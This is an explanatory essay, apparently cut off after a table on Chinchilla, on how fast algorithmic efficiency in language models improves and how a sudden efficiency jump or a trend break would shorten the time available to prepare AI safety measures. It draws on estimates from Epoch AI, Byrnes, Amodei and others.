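# Sudden efficiency gains in deep learning and the time left to prepare safety measures

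## The argument and the measures needed to test it

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which developers build neural networks, programs that can have billions of adjustable numbers, and train them on examples until they do a task well. Developers can improve such a system by training it with more computing power. They can also find better network designs, training methods or data, so that the same computing power produces a better system. The research institute Epoch AI, which tracks these efficiency gains in its series *AI software progress*, notes that they are often called algorithmic progress.

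Efficiency gains matter for safety because they affect timing. If they come fast enough, or if one very large gain comes without warning, developers might build AI that matches human abilities before anyone has worked out how to control it.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Language models go through two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. It assigns probabilities to what comes next in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers to improve its predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes this stage as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. Post-training is everything afterwards, mainly reinforcement learning,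 in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) says that during post-training models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants.

### Four premises and two people who hold most of them

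The argument runs as follows.

1. Efficiency improvements keep coming.
2. Their effects multiply, both with one another and with growth in compute.
3. Human-level capability therefore arrives sooner than growth in compute alone implies.
4. Safety work takes calendar time that does not shrink to match.

If all four hold, there is a real chance that human-level AI arrives before the safety measures for it do.

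The pseudonymous writer porby gave an early and vivid version of the argument in *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (2022), which put the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about 2030. The essay used "AGI" to mean AI capable enough to threaten humanity's future if people misused it or if it pursued the wrong aims, a slightly different standard from matching humans.

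Most of the case rests on how immature the field looked. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, performs a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it cannot divide large integers in one step, but it could write stories and working code. If such a crude design captures that much of what people call intelligence, porby reasoned, a modestly better one might capture far more. Better designs also seemed easy to find. Many advances began as hunches that nobody could explain until years later, and newcomers made real contributions within months. Even the transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models, seemed to porby to dominate because it arrived early and was easy to train on many chips at once.

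From this porby concluded, with more than 90% confidence, that the chips of 2022 were already enough for AGI, given the right software. New designs could then bring the field to AGI "in one round of research papers". The usual name for this is an overhang, meaning unused compute or unapplied research that lets capability rise quickly once an obstacle goes away.

The fourth premise also appears in porby's argument. Porby thought humanity would probably be fine if AGI took a hundred years, because safety research was growing and would have time to influence how people designed these systems. In porby's view, humanity would not be fine if current designs somehow scaled up to AGI the next day.

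The essay does not estimate the size of the improvements still to be found. An academic who commented on it doubted that easy ones remained, arguing that if designs slightly better than the transformer had been within reach, the large companies would have found them after 2017. A reply pointed out that researchers choose the transformer partly because colleagues know it and can use the results, and that variations on it gave them enough to work on for a long time. This reply defends the first premise, but it fits a long run of refinements at least as well as a sudden replacement.

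In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls efficiency gains "compute multipliers". A 2x multiplier lets a developer get for $5 million a result that used to cost $10 million. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds such improvements, frequently small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and once in a while very large ones of about 10x.

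Amodei also supplied a missing step between the second premise and the third. Cheaper training brings human-level AI closer only if developers spend the savings on more capable models. He reported that companies typically spend more on training after an efficiency gain, because a more intelligent system is worth so much.

However, Amodei's essay is about chip exports to China and does not argue for the fourth premise. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released cheap models that came close to American ones in some respects, and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%. Despite the headlines, Amodei judged DeepSeek's costs to be on the existing trend at best, and he did not change his forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The third premise compares the arrival date with a forecast based on compute alone. If a forecast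 already includes the usual efficiency gains, only gains beyond those bring the date forward.

The second premise has a double-counting problem, which Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects in Amodei's figures. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back up to 60%, which could be called a 1.5x efficiency gain. But multiplying that gain by the growth in compute counts the same progress twice if the growth already includes the new chips at full value.

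Byrnes's second objection is to the first premise. He separates improvements to the learning algorithm from better data, techniques that let a model handle longer texts, and changes such as training models to reason, which he thinks do not translate well into "efficiency". Gains from tuning software to particular hardware are another category, and they have a limit because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model and that he wrote the piece quickly. The double-counting point does not depend on his experience, though, and it applies to any estimate that multiplies hardware growth by software growth.

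### From compute multipliers to effective compute

All of this assumes that more compute reliably improves results. Scaling laws describe how performance improves with scale. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each step costs ten times as much as the last, which is why a method that cuts costs by a constant factor is so valuable.

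The general name for Amodei's multiplier is compute-equivalent gain. If a new method with compute *C*/*f* matches the performance of the old method with compute *C*, the gain is *f*.

If an old method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new method needs 2.5 × 10^24, the efficiency gain is 4x. Suppose the developer then uses the new method to train a larger model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The old method would have needed four times as much, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, to do as well. That figure is the new model's effective compute, which is its actual training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gains. An unrelated 1.2x improvement would raise effective compute to 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP. This is 14.4 times the compute of the original run, with a factor of 3 from additional training compute and a factor of 4.8 from efficiency.

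Four of Amodei's 1.2x improvements multiply to roughly 2x, and about thirteen multiply to 10x. A steady supply of small findings can therefore produce as large a gain as a breakthrough, provided the findings are independent, because the gains from two fixes for the same waste will not multiply.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use an equation from which the same quantity follows:

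capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b*, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). This factor is the compute-equivalent gain. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, because the training recipe stayed the same within each family. The average was 0.168.

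Effective compute is defined exactly, but measurements of it are so far very imprecise. The published scores are 1.60 for OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. With the average *k*, that difference corresponds to about a 500-fold increase in effective compute. However, the three Llama families gave values of *k* between 0.12 and 0.20, and across that range the estimate runs from about 200-fold to about 6,000-fold.

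The equation also gives an improvement the same value at every scale. Ho and colleagues note that this may be wrong, because compute requirements might be falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they lacked the data to check. A scale-dependent gain is an improvement whose compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute. The important ones grow with scale, so they can look minor in a small experiment.

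The choice of models to compare also matters. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Part of it can come from distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Distillation lets developers copy existing abilities with little compute, but somebody still has to build the larger model. New capabilities arrive sooner only if efficiency gains also help the largest models. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the compute of the final training run leaves out much of what other models contributed.

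### Two ways to score capability

Testing whether models reach "the same performance" requires a measure of performance. One possible measure is pretraining loss, the average error of a pretrained model in predicting text it has not seen; lower is better. The error for each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. With natural logarithms, an average of 1.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, and an average of 0.7 to about 50%. OpenAI reports this loss as log-perplexity.

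Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for instance in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later, so a large gain in post-training would leave the loss unchanged.

The other candidate is performance on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Each benchmark is useful only for a short time, as Epoch AI explains in its plain-language account of the method. It can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one when both score zero, or a good model from a superb one when both score 100%, and models move quickly through the range in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI.

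Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how fast scores change with capability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. As a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

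A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared because other models link their tests, much as chess ratings rank players who have never met. Epoch AI requires at least four scores in the informative range for each model. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so a speed-up in the index cannot come from an assumed trend.

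The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a score of 166. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a ten-point difference should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, an assumption open to challenge, and that old scores can shift a little as new results come in. When the index was launched, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take a human.

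### What "sudden" can mean

People use "sudden jump" for at least three different events. In the strict sense, a jump is a one-off gain much larger than the existing trend would have produced in the same period. On a chart of capability against time, the line steps up and then continues at its old slope. One of Amodei's rare 10x multipliers would qualify if the existing trend would have brought much less over the same months.

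A trend break is a lasting change in the yearly rate, so the gap from the old forecast keeps growing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports one in the best ECI score, which grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes another candidate, in which the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

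A steady trend can also cross an important threshold, so that something impossible last year becomes routine. In the ARC-AGI figures, ten points of steady progress take a model from failing most of the test to passing most of it. Mathematics may be another example. According to Pachocki's post, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. But OpenAI's loss was also falling unusually fast by then, so a threshold and a trend break may both have contributed.

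Planners have to respond differently to each of these events. After a jump, they can correct their forecasts once by making every date earlier. After a trend break, forecast dates further in the future are off by more. When capability rises steadily past a threshold, even a perfectly accurate forecast of it may not indicate the consequences.

### Preparation time and warning time

Preparation time is the calendar time left to build, test and adopt safety measures before a given capability arrives. Warning time is the time between the first clear sign of a dangerous capability and its full arrival.

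A trend break and a jump can occur separately. For example, everyone might expect a capability in 24 months, while a monitoring system takes 18 months to build. If faster but smooth progress brings the capability in 14 months, preparation time is four months too short, even though weaker versions may have been giving clear signs for most of a year. If the capability instead arrives in month 22, in a single step between one model and the next, the monitoring system is ready if work on it began at once, but hasn't been started if everyone was waiting for a clear sign. A jump is therefore most dangerous to plans that rely on warning, while a trend break also harms plans that start early.

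The fourth premise, about preparation time, is the least settled. It would be false if AI sped up safety research as much as everything else. Developers could also deliberately make it false. Pachocki, for example, has proposed that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone.

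Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data how soon an index like the ECI would reveal a trend break. With moderate noise and all models speeding up together, they detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. They also got false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so they recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further. Their method also needs published scores. If a company uses a much stronger model internally for six months before outsiders can test it, everyone else gets six months less warning.

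## The normal pace of efficiency gains, and how a jump moves the date

Whether an efficiency gain counts as a jump depends on how fast efficiency was already improving. A sudden 10x improvement equals about 25 months of ordinary gains if developers normally cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, or about 15 months if they normally cut it to a sixth. Both rates appear in the literature, along with some much faster ones.

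### The long-run trend, 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the long-run rate of efficiency gains from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They gathered results for over 400 models on standard collections of text. About 231 of these had all the information the analysis needed: prediction error, publication date, amount of training data and number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

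They started from a scaling law that earlier researchers had established:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training data. *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as models and datasets grow. Ho and colleagues added time to the equation. They assumed that each year of research has the same effect as making every model larger by one constant percentage and every dataset larger by another, and they estimated both percentages from data. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if better methods doubled the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective data every 13 months, effective compute would double about every 8.4 months.

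"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, usually rounded to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Even the slow end is faster than Moore's law, under which chip performance doubles about every two years. Still, growth in compute contributed more to the improvement of language models over the period studied than better methods did. Two of the same researchers had earlier found a halving time of 9 months in image recognition, so the pace is not unique to language.

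The interval was too narrow, and with updated data it now runs from 1.5x to 64x a year. Later models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a model's date from the effect of its size. The researchers compared about 90 versions of their equation, and versions in which the benefits of scale changed over time predicted unseen results almost as well as the one they chose. All the versions they relied on also assumed that every developer had the same quality of software on any given date, which Anson Ho, the first author, concedes is clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower, or could make it faster.

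The central figure has held up better. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made a separate statistical estimate in 2025 and also got 3x a year, with an interval from 2x to 40x. But the 2024 study covers only pretraining, and its data end before developers began training models to reason at length.

### Progress among the most capable models, and among the cheapest

In 2025, Ho and colleagues applied the capability equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to non-distilled models that had set a new capability record. The equation's term for the quality of algorithms and data rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that by the average slope of 0.168 and exponentiating gives an efficiency gain of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

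This estimate is also very uncertain. It is 4x a year using the slope from Meta's Llama 2 models, 5x using the first Llama models, and 20x using Llama 3.1. Allowing for statistical error as well, the range runs from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x. The researchers are most suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure because they cannot explain why extra compute seems to have helped those models so little.

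Efficiency rose about 9x a year among the models with the highest quality term at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. This rate can differ from the rate for the most capable models because a developer can make a small model extremely efficient even if it is far less capable than the best model in the world.

An analysis from December 2025, included in Epoch AI's survey of estimates, measured catch-up progress directly. Its author sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score level, the author picked out every model that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with more of these models showed a fall of nearly 60-fold a year.

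The individual lines fell by anywhere from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute to train. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less. The fall looked steeper than it was because Grok 3 had used far more compute than that score required, not because training became ten times more efficient in a week.

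A critic argued that the headline result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models with a reputation for inefficiency. When the author repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the claim was wrong, but thought it significant that two models could move the average that much. By then their forecasts were similar. The author expected the compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's models to fall 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, and the critic expected it to fall about 13-fold.

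Other distortions remain. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and models that reason at length need less training compute partly because they use more compute to answer each question. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote much more text per answer. A measure based on prices avoids the second problem if it accounts for the length of answers. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13x a year since 2023. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, so the figure does not isolate efficiency.

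Catch-up can be faster than progress among the most capable models for several reasons. The first developer to reach a capability does not know what will work and may overspend to make sure. Later developers know that the capability is achievable, and often roughly how to achieve it. They can also use the first model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. This saving of more than 30-fold was possible only because BERT already existed.

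The date of the first human-level AI therefore depends on the rate of efficiency gains among the most capable models, while the catch-up rate indicates how quickly others could follow. If the first such system needed 10^27 FLOP, a developer matching it a year later would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP with a 16-fold annual fall in the compute required, and under 2 × 10^25 with a 60-fold fall. Safety measures that depend on only a few companies having the technology would then have little time to work.

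Ho's best guess for software progress of all kinds, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He adds that this guess might change from day to day.

### What the yearly rates count

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that rates like these are much too high as measures of better learning algorithms. He estimates that such improvements have raised efficiency by less than 10x in total since 2018, or around 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data.

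He explains the long-run trend with a thought experiment. Suppose the transformer's efficiency advantage over its predecessor is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. Researchers switch to it in 2018, invent nothing else, and spend the next seven years building larger models. The 2024 study's method would register a further 10x of algorithmic progress, or nearly 40% a year, even though there were no new algorithms in those seven years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues provide the evidence for this reading in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. At small scales, they could account for less than 100x of the 22,000x efficiency gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023, and much of the rest appears to depend on scale.

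One reader replied that the 2024 dataset contains many models of different sizes from after 2018. If later models had been no better than earlier ones of the same size, the method should have found no progress. Byrnes answered that he meant only that the result is easy to misread, not that anyone had made a mistake. Ho has since given Byrnes's argument considerable weight. He notes that a gain of 10x a year would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and that the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain it. He thinks better data probably explains a large share of the gain.

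Byrnes also doubts Amodei's guess that efficiency was improving about 4x a year in early 2025. Over the seven years that Amodei had worked on such models, that rate would multiply to about 16,000x. A commenter pointed out that Amodei gave 4x as the current rate and cited 1.68x for 2020. Byrnes thinks the claim still implies a gain of at least 3,000x, and he suspects that part of this is double counting. Besides the case of idle chips, he describes a company that buys chips that can calculate with less precise numbers. Its engineers adapt their training methods to the chips and cut costs by 1.3x, but an outsider would already have counted that saving as a hardware improvement.

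The most detailed reply came from a reader who had collected published figures on the share of chip capacity that large training runs use. The figures were 30% in 2019, 46% for a Google model in 2022 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, with a high of 55%. The reader was objecting to the first version of the essay, which had allowed for gains of up to 20x from tuning runs to use more of that capacity. But the figures support the charge of double counting. Engineers have worked hard to keep ever larger groups of chips busy, and this has kept utilization roughly level as compute has grown.

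The same reader listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One of them, a training procedure called Muon, may give a 2x gain by itself. Gundlach answered that both his paper and the 2024 study end in mid-2023, before most of these techniques appeared. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5x to its present 10x.

Another exchange concerned Gopher, a model family that Google DeepMind trained in 2021. Gopher used about a tenth of the compute to match two open families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a test of common sense. The reader took this as evidence of a large efficiency gain that nobody could trace to a published algorithm. Byrnes thought the training data was a more likely cause, since Gopher's included about twenty times as much text from books. Either way, the older models were more efficient, which is a problem for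 any method that infers software quality from the date.

Whether a saving comes from data or algorithms matters little for a forecast, because either kind reduces the compute needed to reach a target. For this reason, several readers wanted to count reinforcement learning and artificially generated data as efficiency gains. Byrnes's essay is most useful as a warning about extrapolation, because gains from scaling up an old idea will end when the scaling stops.

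### How many months a jump saves

Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor *r* each year, and that a capability requires a fixed amount of it, *T*. If the leading developer now has *E*, the wait in years is

ln(*T*/*E*) / ln *r*

Now let someone discover a one-off gain of size *k*. (This *k* is the size of the gain, not the slope in the capability equation.) The developer has *kE* instead of *E*, and the wait becomes shorter by

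ln *k* / ln *r*

Neither *T* nor *E* appears in the result, so a gain brings the date forward by the same number of months whether the target was two years away or ten, as long as the target lies beyond the jump. The time saved grows with the logarithm of the gain, so a 100x gain saves only twice as much time as a 10x gain.

The growth factor *r* is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly gain in efficiency. With compute growing 4.1x a year and efficiency 6x, *r* is about 25. A 2x jump in efficiency then brings the date forward by about 2.6 months, and a 10x jump by about 8.6 months.

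The compute figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the compute of leading language models at 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. A rate of 4.1x is therefore possible but near the bottom of the range. An average since 2020 could also hide a recent slowdown. The largest training run listed in *Trends in AI* is for Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Ho also observed in February that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

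There are reasons to expect slower growth in future as well. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5x a year. The leading companies' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the chips, but Epoch AI expects its growth to slow toward the overall rate once that share is large. Developers have also been lengthening training runs by about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that the longest could reach this limit around 2027.

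The effect of different assumptions is as follows.

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency gain per year | *r* | Months saved by a 2x gain | Months saved by a 10x gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 10x | 50 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 5x | 6x | 30 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| 4.1x | 6x | 25 | 2.6 | 8.6 |
| 2.5x | 6x | 15 | 3.1 | 10.2 |
| none | 6x | 6 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| none | 3x | 3 | 7.6 | 25.2 |

A given jump moves the date less when the normal pace is faster. Someone who believes that ordinary progress is very rapid should expect human-level AI soon, but also expect a 10x discovery to bring it forward by only seven or eight months. If compute had stopped growing and efficiency improved 3x a year, the same discovery would bring it forward by more than two years.

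The rows without compute growth may understate the saving. If part of the measured efficiency gain comes from applying old ideas at larger scale, efficiency would improve more slowly once compute stopped growing, and *r* would be even lower. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that this effect is small in AI companies' own measurements, because the companies probably update them every few months.

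Another check comes from the essay *My picture of the present in AI*, which attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms. If that share corresponds to 6x a year, compute and everything else contribute a factor of only 1.6 to 3.3. Multiplying the two gives an *r* between 9 and 20, so a 10x gain would save between 9 and 12 months.

We can also calculate the saving without separating hardware from software, which avoids Byrnes's double-counting problem. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale. Ten times as much effective compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. That is 8.4 months of progress at the usual rate, close to the 8.6 months from the formula. The lowest and highest slopes among the Llama families give 6 and 10 months. This saving is proportional to the slope, so it varies much less than the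 estimates of yearly efficiency gains, which depend on the slope exponentially.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes a known target, but nobody knows how much effective compute human-level AI requires. This uncertainty matters most when the target might be close. Consider a forecaster who thinks the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years. With *r* at 25, a 10x discovery shortens the wait by 8.6 months. Most of the forecaster's scenarios still leave some time, but in about 14% of them the capability was due within those 8.6 months anyway, and developers could now reach it as soon as they train a model with the new method. A discovery that shortens the wait by several months on average can therefore carry a substantial chance of leaving no time at all.

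The formula also assumes that capability depends only on effective compute. But a developer may need new data, a long series of experiments, or practice in real workplaces, and a more efficient training method does not shorten those steps in proportion. The method also doesn't help until somebody has trained a model with it. If any of these steps is the bottleneck, the formula overstates the time saved.

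The gain *k* should include only what exceeds the trend. Suppose a discovery improves efficiency 10x over six months, replacing the smaller improvements that developers would otherwise have made. At 6x a year, they would have achieved about 2.4x in that time, so the unexpected part is about 4.1x. With *r* at 25, the discovery brings the date forward by 5.3 months instead of 8.6. The shift could be smaller still if the discovery uses up ideas that would have produced later gains.

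A trend break that doubles ln *r* halves whatever time remains. With *r* at 25, a target that requires 1,000 times today's effective compute is 26 months away. A 10x jump reduces the wait to 17 months, and doubling ln *r* reduces it to 13. For a target that requires a million times today's effective compute, the jump reduces the wait from 52 months to 43, and the doubling reduces it to 26. The jump saves more time than the doubling only if the target is less than about 17 months away at the current rate.

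Doubling the logarithmic rate is hard, because *r* would have to rise from 25 to about 600. If only efficiency gains doubled in logarithmic terms, from 6x to 36x a year, and compute kept growing 4.1x a year, the remaining time would fall by about 36%.

The best models may already have gone through a change nearly that large. Ho and colleagues applied their detection method to real benchmark results and found that capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year after it. The same break appears in the ECI. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about three years at the old rate and eighteen months at the new one. The 1.95x increase fell just short of the 2x that the researchers had set as their threshold for an acceleration. The loss data that Cotra and Denain analysed suggest that the pace may have changed again in February 2026.

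### Steady progress that crosses a threshold

A forecaster can predict a trend correctly and still find the result abrupt. Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, gives the example of horses. Engineers improved engines steadily for about two centuries after the steam engine was invented around 1700, and horses remained in use for most of that time. Then, between 1930 and 1950, about 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. Engines had become good enough and cheap enough to do the horses' work, without any sudden large improvement.

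The change was fast compared with the history of engines, but it still took twenty years, during which the number of horses fell by about 11% a year. Farmers could not buy the machines they needed all at once. Software can spread faster, though companies also need time to reorganize their work around it.

Progress in computer chess can be measured precisely with the Elo system, which rates players so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. According to Jones, chess programs gained about 50 points a year for four decades. He writes that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000, and would lose 90% ten years later. These figures do not quite agree. Under the standard Elo formula, a swing from a 90% expected score to 10% takes about 760 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. But even that steady pace, with no jump, would produce a rapid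 reversal, with the grandmaster's expected score falling from 81% to 19% in ten years.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for jumps in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. It found none worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and the largest notable exception to regular growth was a four-year jump in 2008. Like ln *k* / ln *r*, this measure expresses a jump as the time that ordinary progress would have taken. A 10x efficiency gain today is small by that standard, because with *r* at 25 it would take a gain of more than 300,000x to equal four years of progress.

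How sudden the computers' victory at chess looked depended on which human players they were compared with. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882 for the highest on record, and programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Anyone who followed their progress across the whole range had decades of warning, but a grandmaster who watched only whether computers could beat grandmasters had perhaps ten or fifteen years between winning easily and almost certainly losing.

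A ten-point increase in the Epoch Capabilities Index raises a model's expected ARC-AGI score from 25% to 72%. That increase would take 20 months at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI reports for models without reasoning training, but less than nine months at the 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared.

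## The transformer and the 2022 correction to training budgets

Two changes explain most of the efficiency gain that researchers have traced in language models up to 2023. Starting in 2017, developers replaced recurrent networks with the transformer, and in 2022 researchers corrected the rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. Both changes improve efficiency more in larger training runs, so whether each looked like a jump depended on how much compute developers had when they adopted it.

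### Reading in sequence and in parallel

Before the transformer, the leading language systems were mostly recurrent networks, and the best-known type was the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network goes through a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It keeps a hidden state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers summarizing the text so far, and updates it at each token:

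*h*(*t*) = *f*(*h*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*))

Here *x*(*t*) is the current token and *h*(*t*) the updated state. Each state must be computed from the one before it. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and extra chips cannot shorten the sequence of updates. Developers can process several texts at once, but chip memory limits how many. Information from the first sentence must also survive every later update to help with the last sentence.

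Researchers had already added a mechanism called attention to recurrent networks to help with this memory problem. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the attention and dropped the recurrence. In each layer, their transformer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of them a list of numbers. The match between one token's query and another token's key gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output for the token is the weighted average of the values:

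Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

where *d* is the length of each key. Within a layer, no token's output depends on another token's output, so the chips can compute all of them at once. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, an LSTM layer needs 1,000 consecutive steps, while a transformer layer needs the same small number of steps for any length. Any token can also draw directly on any earlier one. The price is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. The parallelism helps mainly in training, when the whole text is already available, because a transformer still writes new text one token at a time.

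Parallel processing shortens training without reducing FLOP, so comparisons in FLOP leave this advantage out. But the transformer also learns more from each FLOP in large runs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones, where there was more preceding text to use.

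A recurrent network can compete with a transformer if developers can train it in parallel. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a redesigned LSTM of this kind in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. Across 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, it reached a lower loss than a standard transformer for the same compute. This fits porby's suspicion that the transformer dominates partly because it came early and was easy to train. But the new design arrived years after the transformer, so nobody could have switched to it in 2017.

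### Dividing compute between size and data

Training compute grows with both model size and data, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to make models larger. By their rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. The advice was plausible because larger models learn more from each token, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Developers then built ever larger models but trained them on about the same amount of text as GPT-3.

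For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on 3.2 times as much text. They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model.

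| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 20 |

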